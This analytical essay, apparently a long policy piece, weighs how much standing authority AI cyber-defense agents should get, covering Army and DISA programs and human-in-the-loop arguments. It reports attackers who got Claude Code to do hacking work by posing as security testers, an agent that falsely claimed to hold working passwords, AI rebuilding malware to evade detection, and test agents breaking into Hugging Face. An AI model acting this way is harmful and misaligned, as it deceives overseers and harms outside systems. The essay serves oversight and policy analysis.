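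## AI agents with authority to respond in cyber defense

In the last example, the hospital authorized its agent only to disconnect office laptops for an hour. Security software can already do much more, and the US Army is developing agents that would choose among several responses on its networks. How much authority to give such an agent depends largely on which responses it may use, because staff can correct some mistakes in a minute but may be unable to correct others.

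### Seven responses and their mistakes

| Response | What a mistake costs | How staff undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | An analyst's time | Close the alert |
| Block an outside address | Everyone using that address loses access | Delete the block or let it expire |
| Isolate a machine | Its user stops work, as does anything that relies on the machine | Reconnect it |
| Disable an account | A person or program loses access everywhere | Re-enable the account and restart whatever failed |
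| Change firewall rules | Whole departments can lose contact with each other | Restore the saved rules |
| Install a patch | Software can fail on every machine that received it | Remove the patch or restore a backup, sometimes one machine at a time |
| Act on someone else's system | Harm to people the defender can't see | Usually only the owner can |

The order is rough, since isolating a records server does more harm than disabling one clerk's account.

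False alarms matter more when an agent can act on alerts, because its actions change the network. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* reports an 87 percent success rate in detecting malicious activity for the prototype of Panoptic Junction, an Army monitoring tool. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, has since put the figure at roughly 90 percent, according to The Vanguard USA. Neither figure comes with a false alarm rate. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of malicious events and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000. Among a million events, 100 of them malicious, it would raise 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. An agent that acted on every alert would be wrong about 11 times out of 12.

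Blocking an IP address is easy to reverse, but a mistaken block can be hard to notice. A mobile network may put thousands of people behind one address, and patients who can't reach a hospital's website may give up without complaining. A block that expires after an hour limits the harm even if nobody notices the mistake.

Security tools that isolate a machine usually keep one channel open so staff can reconnect it remotely. If an agent instead shuts off the network port, somebody may have to walk to the machine. Disabling an account can also block recovery if the account belongs to the administrator who would have corrected the error. The hospital should therefore keep an emergency account that the agent can't modify.

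A bad firewall rule can lock administrators out of the firewall. As a safeguard, some firewalls automatically restore the old rules after a few minutes unless somebody confirms the new ones.

Patches are harder to reverse because they change the software itself, and some also convert its stored data to a new format. In November 2026, officials found that patches to the Federal Aviation Administration's communications network may have been one cause of a halt in US flights, according to tv3.lt's *Įsilaužta į JAV karinių oro pajėgų debesų kompiuterijos sistemą*. The patches addressed flaws that AI had found. This is a single report of a tentative finding, and nothing in it indicates that an agent installed the patches. But it shows why an agent's permission to block addresses shouldn't automatically include permission to patch.

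### One intrusion, two defenses

A playbook is a fixed list of steps that security staff write in advance and software runs automatically whenever certain conditions occur. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) distinguish playbooks, which carry out the response that people chose for a situation, from agents, which assess the situation and choose among several permitted responses. They consider systems that do this without real-time human approval to be largely conceptual or at an early stage.

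Suppose an intruder has stolen the password of a billing clerk at the hospital. The table compares a playbook with an agent that may isolate any desktop or laptop but must ask before disabling an account that software uses.

| Time | Intruder | Playbook | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Logs in to the clerk's laptop from an unfamiliar address | Raises an alert | Raises an alert |
| 02:04 | Tries to reach 30 other machines from the laptop | Blocks the address, isolates the laptop and disables the clerk's account | Does the same |
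| 02:07 | Returns from a new address through a scheduling computer, using the backup software's account | Does nothing | Sees that the laptop had reached this computer, and isolates it |
| 02:10 | Starts encrypting patient records, unless someone has stopped the intrusion | Raises an alert | Asks an administrator whether to disable the backup account |

The playbook works well at 02:04 because the staff had foreseen an account that suddenly contacts many machines. They couldn't write the same rule for the backup account, which normally contacts every machine each night. The agent catches the intruder's return by connecting two events that no rule linked.

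The user of the scheduling computer at 02:07 could instead be an engineer from the backup company who is repairing a failed backup and had checked the clerk's laptop earlier that evening. The agent would see nearly the same evidence and would isolate the engineer's computer. If it could also disable the backup account without asking, the hospital would have no fresh backup on a night when an intruder was in its network. The playbook can't make this mistake, for the same reason it can't catch the intruder.

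An intruder who learns a playbook can exploit it. For example, someone who knows that 30 attempted connections will disable an account could make those attempts under the on-call doctor's name to lock the doctor out.

Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that a power company may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds. That speed favors fixed rules over an agent built on a large language model, which usually takes seconds to choose each step. Even in their example, current practice requires human authorization before software changes the logic of the protective relays or switches power on or off.

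### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command defends the Army's networks and attacks adversaries' networks. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people, to build and train AI agents.

The task force trains each agent to the same standard as a person for a specific work role, such as data engineer or host analyst. According to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, a human then watches the agent on a mission, and the agent goes back for retraining when it makes a mistake. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reports that the command has avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost. By August it had 17 "agentic mission elements".

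In October the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Human teams of this kind hunt for intruders on military networks. The agents start in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and move onto the Army's network over time. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* quotes him saying that none of them "have strayed to this point".

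Work roles are a poor basis for deciding what an agent may do, though they are convenient for deciding what to teach it. A human host analyst who finds a machine labelled "test" running a hospital ward's monitors will probably realize that the label is wrong. An agent that has met the same training standard might not, because the standard was written for people, who were assumed to have that kind of judgment already. Retraining also changes the agent, so tasks it previously handled safely may need testing again.

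The command's second check, a governance board, fits the problem better. Ceder, a reporter at Military Times, writes that the board decides whether an agent may do a particular task unsupervised. For example, the board can let an agent sort alerts alone but require a person to approve each isolation.

Eubank said in October that "all work right now is safeguarded" with a human in the loop, but he may not have meant that a person authorizes each action. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quotes him as saying that every machine team checks in with its human team daily and that humans check the agents' work. That could mean approval before each action or review afterward. If an agent isolates a machine at 9 a.m. and a person reviews the decision at 5 p.m., the agent is acting on standing authority. This distinction matters far more for an agent that can disconnect a headquarters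 than for one that only reads logs.

Checking the work may also become the slowest step. According to Ceder, Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or about 125 working days. If checking takes a tenth as long as the officer's work did, one reviewer needs more than 12 days to check what the agent produced in two. The command could add reviewers, check a sample or trust the agent more. Eubank has said he wants to reduce the guardrails incrementally, which carries its own risks.

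### Project Griffin

The Army has so far used AI mainly to find intruders. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) describes NimbusAI, a tool that shows a soldier a likely threat and lets the soldier decide how to intercept it. Project Griffin is meant to automate the response as well.

The project grew out of an exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes a half-day event with executives from 14 technology companies. In the scenario, a Pacific crisis in 2027, an enemy used AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defenses. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* explains that the executives offered suggestions and answered questions, and that nobody simulated the fighting in detail. The exercise therefore shows what officials and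 vendors thought the Army needed, but not how well agents would perform. Amazon Web Services, one of the companies present, later won a Griffin award.

In August the Army asked industry for a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node. Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces the main requirements. The system would take in security alerts, separate real threats from false alarms, and respond automatically, for instance by isolating a machine, on the Army's portion of the Defense Department's network. It would act through security tools the Army already uses and open a ticket for every action so people could reconstruct events later.

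DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* adds that the system would have seven response functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching. Their risks vary widely, and the Army wants administrators to be able to set a confidence threshold for each level of response.

A simple calculation shows why one threshold for everything would be a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *L* the loss that a response would prevent if it is real, and *C* the cost of responding if it isn't. Responding is worthwhile on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or:

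*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose that needlessly isolating a hospital laptop costs $60, while an infection that spreads from it would cost $6,000. The hospital should isolate the laptop if the chance of infection is more than about 1 percent, even though most such isolations will be needless. If needlessly isolating the records server costs $30,000 and a successful attack on it would cost $90,000, the threshold rises to 25 percent.

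The same formula helps to explain a proposal from the exercise. Pugh asked whether human involvement should vary with the situation, since the Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime, and Eubank's staff began work on a "risk acceptance continuum". If the loss from an attack on the records server tripled to $270,000, the threshold would fall from 25 to 10 percent. But a wrong response can also do more harm in a conflict, because a unit may need the isolated server to fight. People would also have to judge how the situation has changed when their information is worst, as with conditional control of nuclear weapons.

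Thresholds also depend on accurate probabilities. A model's judgments at 90 percent confidence may be right much less than 90 percent of the time, and an intruder will try to make hostile activity look harmless. The Army could compare past confidence scores with what investigators later found, but the results might not apply to a new kind of attack.

The Army wants two further controls. A "master kill switch" would stop pending autonomous actions at the higher response levels within seconds, and an "undo" function would reverse commands that the system has already sent. The kill switch doesn't affect completed actions, and the undo function can reconnect a machine but can't restore the working time its user lost. Both also depend on somebody noticing a mistake in time.

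The August call was open for a week and drew 108 submissions. The Army narrowed them to ten companies and, in late October, announced awards to Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology. In *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, Harper (2026) puts the pilot's combined value at $2.6 million, which is tiny by Pentagon standards. World Wide Technology is working with Crogl to connect AI agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use. The Army doesn't appear to have published any results by early December.

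The Army also hasn't settled how much the system may do alone. According to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, Pugh spoke in August of agents responding with a human operator "or perhaps in the future even autonomously" and acknowledged open policy and legal questions. By October he was describing an autonomous response either within parameters that a human operator had set or in conjunction with an operator. Only the first is clearly standing authority. The Vanguard USA quotes Eubank as saying the question would be whether "we as humans" are ready to let the agent act.

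### Letting AI write the rules

The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's shared network, has described a more gradual approach. Brian Hermann, its acquisition executive for cyber, would like to automate 75 to 80 percent of what a defensive operator does each day. MeriTalk reports that under his plan, AI would first propose response rules for people to review and approve. As operators grew comfortable with them, some rules would take effect "right out of the gate".

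This combines playbooks with AI. A model writes the rule, and ordinary software can then carry it out. This lets staff read a rule and test it on last week's traffic before it affects live systems.

Even the cautious first phase involves standing authority, because a person who approves a rule authorizes every case it covers rather than each action separately. For example, a rule might isolate any machine that contacts a suspicious address, and the address might turn out to belong to a printer company's update service. If 3 percent of the machines on a 10,000-machine network contacted it in an hour, the rule would isolate 300 machines, whereas an agent that made the same misjudgment about one machine would isolate only that machine.

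In the later phase, nobody would review the rule before it took effect, so the AI would effectively be granting authority to other software. A reasonable middle step would be to apply a new rule to ten machines for its first hour and extend it only after a person had looked at the results.

Hermann doesn't think the department is ready to let AI make such decisions independently at scale. He worries that an adversary could poison or hijack the AI, and that nobody yet knows how to accredit its decisions (certify them as safe enough to use). Poisoning would be particularly harmful here because an intruder who corrupted the data behind the rules might get the system to write a rule that ignored the intrusion.

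His colleague Alex Hornberger also argued for automating routine security work at an event on 2 December. MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats* reports that another speaker, Chris Cardran of the security software company Splunk, wanted a human in the loop because responses "could actually cause some damage". The two views are compatible if automation handles blocks and alerts while people approve responses that could interrupt important work. Hornberger also recommended dividing networks into small segments, which limits how far an intruder can spread while a response waits for a person's approval.

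### Inside the network and outside it

None of this gives an agent permission to act on somebody else's computer. The hospital owns its laptops, can see what they are doing and can reconnect them after a mistake. Its administrators have authority over those laptops, so they can delegate it to an agent. They have no authority over another company's computer, even if it is being used to attack the hospital, and breaking into it would be a crime in most countries.

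The risk of error is also higher outside the hospital's own network. Intruders often work through machines they have taken over, so the attacking computer may belong to a school that knows nothing about the attack. The hospital can't tell what else that computer does. If an agent shut the computer down by mistake, the hospital might have no way to turn it back on or find out who had been harmed. When the computer is in another country, that country's government may regard the response as an attack.

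An agent can still respond to an outside attacker by blocking the attacker's address at the hospital's own firewall and sending the evidence to the attacker's internet provider. The provider, which has authority over its own network, can then decide whether to cut off the connection.

The boundary isn't perfectly clear, as the case of the contractor's laptop that monitored dialysis machines elsewhere showed. Yazdinejad and colleagues give the example of a grid operator that isolates a substation and unintentionally disrupts neighbouring systems, possibly across a border. An organization with such connections should list them and require a person's approval before an agent acts on them, or agree on the response with its neighbours in advance.

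The Army needs the distinction more than most organizations because the same command is responsible for both kinds of action. Besides its defensive agents, the Army is seeking an offensive one under a project called ECHOTRIBBLE. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed the project, based on documents sent to contractors. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* quotes a requirement that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight" and notes that it isn't known whether a working tool exists.

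Eubank describes Task Force Lexington's agents as helping to operate, secure, defend and attack networks. An agent that can find a weakness in the Army's network to fix it can probably find one in an adversary's. But a good record in defense is weak evidence that an agent would be safe to use in attack, where its operators know less about the machines it reaches and can undo less of what it does. The governance board should therefore make a separate decision, with its own approvers and tests, before allowing an agent to act outside the Army's network. Defensive agents shouldn't hold credentials or tools that work outside it.

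## The argument that machine-speed attack requires standing authority

The Army wants defensive agents that respond by themselves because it expects attacks to become too fast and too numerous for its staff. Brandon Pugh, its principal cyber advisor, said Project Griffin started from the premise of "thousands of autonomous attacks", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. People who argue from such attacks to standing authority generally reason as follows:

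1. An attack does its damage before a person can approve a response.
2. The damage outweighs the cost of mistaken responses.
3. People can specify the right responses in advance.
4. Therefore, people must also grant the authority to respond in advance.

Jan Kallberg, a research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, made this argument in a 2020 opinion article for C4ISRNet, a defense news site. He wrote that intercontinental missiles had forced Cold War planners to authorize action beforehand. He expected network defenders to run out of time in the same way, and wrote that their alternative to leading in real time "would be to pre-authorize". But he wanted people to keep the decisions about strategy and intent while machines made the tactical moves.

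A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, adds an argument about competition. AI can shrink the time needed to notice and understand an attack almost to nothing, but a person at the "decide" step limits the whole cycle to human speed. An adversary who removed that person could act orders of magnitude faster.

Officials have mostly endorsed parts of the argument. Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, who then led Army Cyber Command, compared automated networks to aircraft that fly and land on autopilot, and said it is "not scary to run a network in an automated way" (Demarest, *US cyber leaders look to AI to augment network activities*, 2023). Alex Hornberger of the Defense Information Systems Agency complained that agencies had "tried to people our way out of problems" by having more staff read logs, according to MeriTalk. Pugh has said that attackers will use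 AI regardless of the rules, so the Army can't let fear hold it back (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026).

None of these officials has publicly drawn the whole conclusion, and some of their colleagues reject it. In MeriTalk's *DAF Cyber Adviser*, Wanda Jones-Heath, the Air Force department's principal cyber adviser, says that "the human must always make a decision".

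### Fast steps in slow campaigns

Feaver and Geers supported both sides of this argument in 2017. They wrote that a cyberattack has often done its damage before commanders can collect evidence and prepare a response. Even pre-delegating authority to an officer might therefore be too slow, and they expected some automated authority to be "inevitable", especially for defending networks. But they also wrote that an intrusion as a whole usually moves at human speed.

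The two statements are compatible because code runs almost instantly once an attacker triggers it, but getting it into position can take a long time. Feaver and Geers cite Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who said in 2010 that a president could bomb a factory at any time, whereas a sophisticated cyberattack needs months or years of preparation. A defender who detects the preparation has time to consult, though AI could shorten that time by speeding up the preparation too.

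Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first well-documented case. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful. The group got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to do 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by posing as security testers. At its peak, the agent carried out several operations a second.

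The campaign as a whole was much slower than that. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator took five to twenty minutes to approve what to steal. Some work continued across sessions over several days.

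These attackers kept a person at the "decide" step, which took about 1 to 14 percent of the time in each example. They had good reason to, since Anthropic found that Claude sometimes claimed to have working passwords when it didn't. Unlike an attacker, however, a defender can't choose when to pause.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes faster operations, mostly by criminals, in which people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The table gives the times Anthropic has published for four operations.

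| Operation | What the attackers did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Extracted and sorted one database | 2 to 6 hours |
| Breach of a software company | Went from first access to bulk theft | "Hours" |
| Takeover of a company's cloud systems | Went from one stolen developer credential to full control | About 3 hours |
| Theft of login tokens | Took tokens for more than 40 companies' cloud accounts | About 34 hours |

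The last of these works out to about one company every 50 minutes. An administrator who needs 15 minutes to approve a response could have intervened in any of the four if an alert had come early enough.

But none of these figures isolates the damaging step, which can be far shorter. Suppose an intruder takes three hours to reach the hospital's patient records, then copies 60 gigabytes of them at 100 megabytes a second, which takes ten minutes. If the first alert comes an hour into the intrusion, the administrator has two hours to act before the copying starts. If the copying itself triggers the first alert, an administrator who takes 15 minutes to approve a disconnection will do so five minutes after the copying ends. Attacks therefore often outrun human approval when they are detected late, but usually not when they are detected early, so a hospital that improves its detection needs less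 standing authority.

Anthropic's evidence is limited because the company sees only attacks that use its own models, chose the most notable cases, and promotes AI for cyber defense.

The Cipher Brief relies on a different measure, the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and the trackers project that it will reach one minute by 2028. These figures show how soon attackers can start, which is a reason to patch faster, but they don't measure how long an intruder then needs to do damage. The clock is therefore weak support for standing authority to isolate machines. Standing authority to patch them would be riskier, because patching is among the harder responses to undo.

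### What simulated attacks add

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the model finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten.

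These results show that AI can chain many steps together without help, but they don't measure speed. The 20 hours is an estimate of how long the work would take a human, and AISI reported how much text the models processed, not how long they ran. The models also started with network access, faced no active defenders, and were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI was still describing its simulations this way in July 2026.

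*AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that under defensive pressure, AI attackers left warning signs, failed at long sequences of steps and triggered honeypots, which are decoy systems. The warning signs give people more time to decide how to respond. Honeypot alerts are reliable enough for software to act on alone, because almost anyone who logs in to a honeypot is an intruder. The Army plans to use AI agents to lure attackers away from its most valuable systems, according to The Vanguard USA.

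Attackers may soon become harder to detect. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then beat that trend. The Modern War Institute reports that the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that AI models would fundamentally reshape cyber operations within months.

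Pugh's "thousands of autonomous attacks" also points to a problem of volume, which may justify standing authority better than speed does. If one analyst needs five minutes to judge each alert, 1,000 alerts take 83 hours, so most approvals will come too late even if each attack lasts a day. Automatic sorting would shorten the queue but wouldn't remove it if most alerts were real.

An attacker's total activity can exceed what any one defender has to handle. Anthropic describes a criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, but each company had only its own intrusion to handle. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* predicts that future agents will work through an entire sector in parallel at a speed humans can't match. That would overwhelm an organization that defends many networks at once, such as the Army or a large security contractor, much sooner than it would overwhelm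 a single hospital.

### When acting at once is worth the mistakes

Feaver and Geers doubted that the likely damage justified the risks of cyber pre-delegation. The effects of cyberattacks are often temporary, they noted, and Americans tolerate a steady stream of minor ones. On the other hand, many responses are cheap and easily reversed as well. The threshold formula given for Project Griffin weighs *p*, the chance that an alarm is real, against *L*, the loss that acting at once would avert, and *C*, the cost of a false response. That formula decides only between acting and doing nothing. Deciding between acting at once and asking a person first takes three more quantities:

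- *D* is the loss that acting after the human delay would avert.
- *m* is the chance that a person wrongly refuses to respond to a real attack.
- *h* is the chance that a person catches a false alarm.

Acting at once gains *pL* on average from real attacks and loses (1 − *p*)*C* to false alarms. Asking first gains *p*(1 − *m*)*D*, because the person approves most real responses but approves them late. It loses (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*C*, because the person lets some false alarms through. Subtracting one result from the other shows that standing authority is better when:

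*p* × (*L* − (1 − *m*) × *D*) > (1 − *p*) × *h* × *C*

The left side is the harm from delay and wrong refusals, and the right side is the harm from false responses that a person would have prevented.

For illustration, let *p* be 0.5, *L* 100, *D* 20, *m* 0.05 and *h* 0.8. The left side is 0.5 × (100 − 19), or 40.5, and the right side is 0.4*C*, so the agent should act alone only if *C* is below about 101. Needlessly isolating a laptop might cost 1, so the agent should do that alone. Needlessly shutting down a vital server might cost 500, so it shouldn't do that alone.

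If early detection meant that a person could still avert 95 of the 100 after the delay, the left side would fall to about 4.9 and the break-even cost to about 12. The agent should then act alone only on responses that fall below that cost, such as isolating the laptop.

The rule compares only two options, acting immediately and asking first, but sometimes doing neither is better. The table adds this third option and uses the same illustrative numbers, except where a row changes one of them.

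| Case | Act at once | Ask first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the laptop | 49.5 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Shut down the server | −200 | −40.5 | 0 |
| Shut down the server, and the reviewer catches only 10% of false alarms | −200 | −215.5 | 0 |
| Shut down the server, and the alarm has a 95% chance of being real | 70 | 13 | 0 |

On these numbers, shutting down the server at a 50 percent alarm is a bad idea even with a fairly good reviewer. It would be worth considering only if the reviewer caught more than 96 percent of false alarms.

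The third row bears on a popular argument for standing authority. The Cipher Brief says that when people approve machine decisions they can't check, they add delay without adding safety. It cites ProPublica's reporting on Microsoft, which had American "digital escorts" enter changes to government cloud systems for engineers in China. The escorts often didn't understand the changes they were approving. ARI also expects short decision times to turn supervision into rubber-stamping, and War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, predicts that overloaded staff will bundle decisions and lose whatever advantage human judgment had.

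If they are right, *h* is low and the rule favours standing authority, even for the server. But acting at once still loses 200 on average, and it is the better choice only because asking this way loses more. A hospital in this position should improve the review or the alarm, or remove the option of shutting down the server. The Cipher Brief similarly recommends either giving reviewers enough time or a narrow enough task to check properly, or admitting that the machine is deciding and designing controls for that.

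Better alarms help most. If an intruder triggers a honeypot and the chance of a real attack rises to 95 percent, shutting down the server immediately becomes by far the best choice.

Most seriously, the rule leaves out errors that strike many systems at once. It adds up false alarms one at a time, so it counts 1,000 laptops lost together the same as 1,000 lost on different days, even though losing them together could close the hospital. The rule also takes *p* as given, although an intruder can stage false alarms to provoke a harmful response. Its quantities aren't independent, since a reviewer who takes longer will catch more false alarms but prevent less damage. Using the rule also requires someone to express lost working hours and harm to patients in the same units, which is partly a moral judgment.

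Barrett's comparison with autopilot overlooks the intruder. Bad weather can confuse an autopilot, but an intruder can also study an automated defense and adjust to it. The comparison works better for routine network maintenance than for defense against someone trying to cause a wrong response.

### Whether people can specify the response in advance

Kallberg named two weaknesses in his proposal. Defenders plan for attacks using their own picture of the network, so they leave out routes they wrongly believe are secure. Attackers can also probe the automatic responses until they learn how to avoid triggering them.

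AI has since automated much of that probing. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents kept checking whether security products had detected its malware. When a product detected it, the agents rebuilt the malware until that product no longer recognized it. A rule that isolates any machine carrying a known malicious file wouldn't stop this group for long.

Feaver and Geers concluded that cyber pre-delegation might have to be looser than the nuclear kind, because nobody could write careful conditions for unforeseen attacks. Antivirus companies were already collecting more than 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day, and many attacks still went undetected. The risk of surprise is therefore a reason to grant authority in advance, but also to expect that its limits will be poorly drawn.

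The best reply is that a response doesn't have to be designed for a particular attack. Disconnecting a laptop stops malware from spreading whether the malware is new or old. Feaver and Geers observe that defenders can stop most attacks, at least for the moment, without knowing who the attackers are or what they want. So people can list useful responses in advance even though they can't list the attacks. But they can't fully specify when each response is appropriate or what should follow it.

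In 2008, the Pentagon found malicious code on the networks of US Central Command, its headquarters for the Middle East. The code had arrived on a flash drive plugged into a laptop in the region, so the Pentagon banned flash drives worldwide. Officials could choose this simple measure only once they knew how the code had got in. Few of them would have wanted software to impose the ban on every unit at the first alert.

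A planned sequence can also make things worse. If the hospital's rule is to isolate an infected server and restore it from last night's backup, an intruder who has tampered with that backup could get back in. A French-speaking activist in Anthropic's 2026 report had tampered with a victim's backups in this way. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model saved time and money by building on a break-in that a different model had left behind. An automatic response that removes only part of an intrusion may therefore make the next attacker's job easier.

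An AI agent might notice that the backup looked wrong and try something else, which is a good reason to prefer it to a fixed rule. But then its owner would set a goal and some limits, and the agent would choose the response. Kallberg's argument assumes that people choose the responses beforehand. They do when they write playbooks, which attackers can learn to evade, but much less so when they use agents. The case for giving an agent standing authority must therefore depend on how well its limits contain a response that nobody foresaw.

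### Who should hold the authority

Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that the authority should go to an AI agent. Feaver and Geers point out that system administrators already have the authority to protect their own networks, so many threats may require no new delegation. A hospital could let the night-shift analyst disconnect a server without calling the director, which would remove one delay and keep the decision with a human. That wouldn't help against an attack that takes seconds, but a fixed rule might, and staff can test a rule more thoroughly than an agent. The agent's advantage is greatest when an attack is too fast or too large for the analyst and too unfamiliar for the rule.

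The argument is also much weaker outside the defender's own network, where mistakes are harder to see and undo. Feaver and Geers thought a serious counterattack would take so much human planning that advance authority might save little time. They allowed for rare emergencies in which nobody could be consulted, but suggested that even then the defender should damage an adversary's data or computers only if nothing else could stop a grievous attack.

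The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy is less cautious. It promises to adopt AI agents that "securely scale network defense and disruption", which covers both defense and attack. The researchers writing in Just Security accept that states will want highly autonomous agents for attack, but they would require executive-level authorization and a documented risk assessment before each high-risk offensive operation. An attacker usually chooses when to begin, so waiting for that approval does much less harm than it would to a defender whose records are already being copied.

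## The argument for keeping a human decision

A hospital may lose its records while it waits for an administrator to approve an AI agent's action, so the case for waiting depends on what the administrator adds. One possible benefit is judgment, because people can notice situations the rules don't cover. Another is responsibility, because somebody should answer for a harmful choice. Pausing for a human decision may also stop automatic responses from provoking each other. Finally, an agent given standing authority may not keep to its terms.

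### What people notice

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the Soviet bunker that received warnings from satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov's job was to report an attack to his superiors, but he told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles, that ground radars had detected nothing, and that he distrusted the new satellite system. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the false warnings.

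Petrov asked whether five missiles made sense as a way to start a nuclear war, though no rule required him to. He relied on general knowledge that nobody had built into the computer. But his judgment was less reliable than the outcome suggests. He said afterwards that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even, and if the United States had opened with a small strike on Soviet command posts, the same reasoning would have delayed the response. People also see attacks that aren't happening, as the crew of the Vincennes did when they mistook an airliner for a fighter.

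*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) defends human judgment with a case in which Ramos's own failed. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorized them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were hurt.

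Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome. But his story is awkward evidence for per-action authorization, since an experienced person approved the shot and every report he received pointed the same way. Ramos's argument is more convincing about city streets, where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace. He may concede too much, because the Tornado and the Gettysburg's jets were flying in such settings.

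Those who favour standing authority can answer that once somebody has made a good judgment, engineers can turn it into a rule. If the Soviet system had required ground radar to confirm a satellite warning, it would have rejected the 1983 alarm even with a tired or frightened officer on duty. Such a rule doesn't help in situations nobody has written a rule for. An AI agent might help there because it can weigh facts that no rule mentions, as the hospital's agent did when it linked the clerk's laptop to the scheduling computer.

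The argument from judgment is therefore weaker against an agent than against a fixed system. But a person may still know things the agent can't access. The C-RAM operator knows about the helicopter, and the night analyst may have met the backup engineer in the corridor.

### Who answers for the choice

Ramos told his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his own. Such accountability is fair, and it is also useful because it gives people a reason to take care beforehand and gives the injured, and anyone trying to prevent a repeat, someone who can explain the choice. Some philosophers argue that autonomous systems create a responsibility gap because the operator didn't choose the target, the programmer couldn't foresee it, and nobody can punish software.

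Defenders of standing authority usually reply that whoever grants it already answers for its use. An Aegis captain who activates a doctrine statement is responsible for what the ship then fires at. The captain may even be a better person to hold responsible than the 22-year-old lieutenant who approved the shot at the Tornado. The captain has months to consider the statement, while the lieutenant had seconds and relied on equipment that other people had chosen.

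This reply works well for fixed systems but only partly for agents. An organization can pay for any harm its agent causes, foreseen or not, but blaming a person is fair only if that person could have foreseen roughly what would happen. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated and published a long account, so the company did answer for the break-in, but nobody there had chosen to attack Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) faults the company for missing several earlier signals. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents in a test, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. That advice was a mistake, but a much smaller decision than choosing to break into another company.

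An organization can narrow the accountability gap by having a named person sign each grant of authority, state the worst harm it could cause, and sign again when it expires. The hospital's director could sign for an agent that can disconnect at most 20 laptops a night, because the worst case is easy to describe. If nobody can describe the worst case, the grant is too broad for anyone to answer for. Requiring approval of each action isn't necessarily better, because an approver who can't check an action can't fairly answer for it either.

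### Responses that provoke each other

Suppose two rival states both let software answer hostile acts automatically, and let *q* be the chance that one side's action sets off a response from the other. Counting the first action, an exchange then lasts 1/(1 − *q*) actions on average. That is two actions if *q* is 0.5 and ten if *q* is 0.9. Now suppose that one state has a person review its responses, and that the person stops half of them. Its own chance of responding falls from 0.9 to 0.45. If the automatic side acts first, the average exchange becomes:

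(1 + 0.45) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.45) ≈ 2.4 actions

So a human decision on one side can calm an exchange even if the other side remains fully automatic. However, the calculation leaves out severity, and each response may be harsher than the last.

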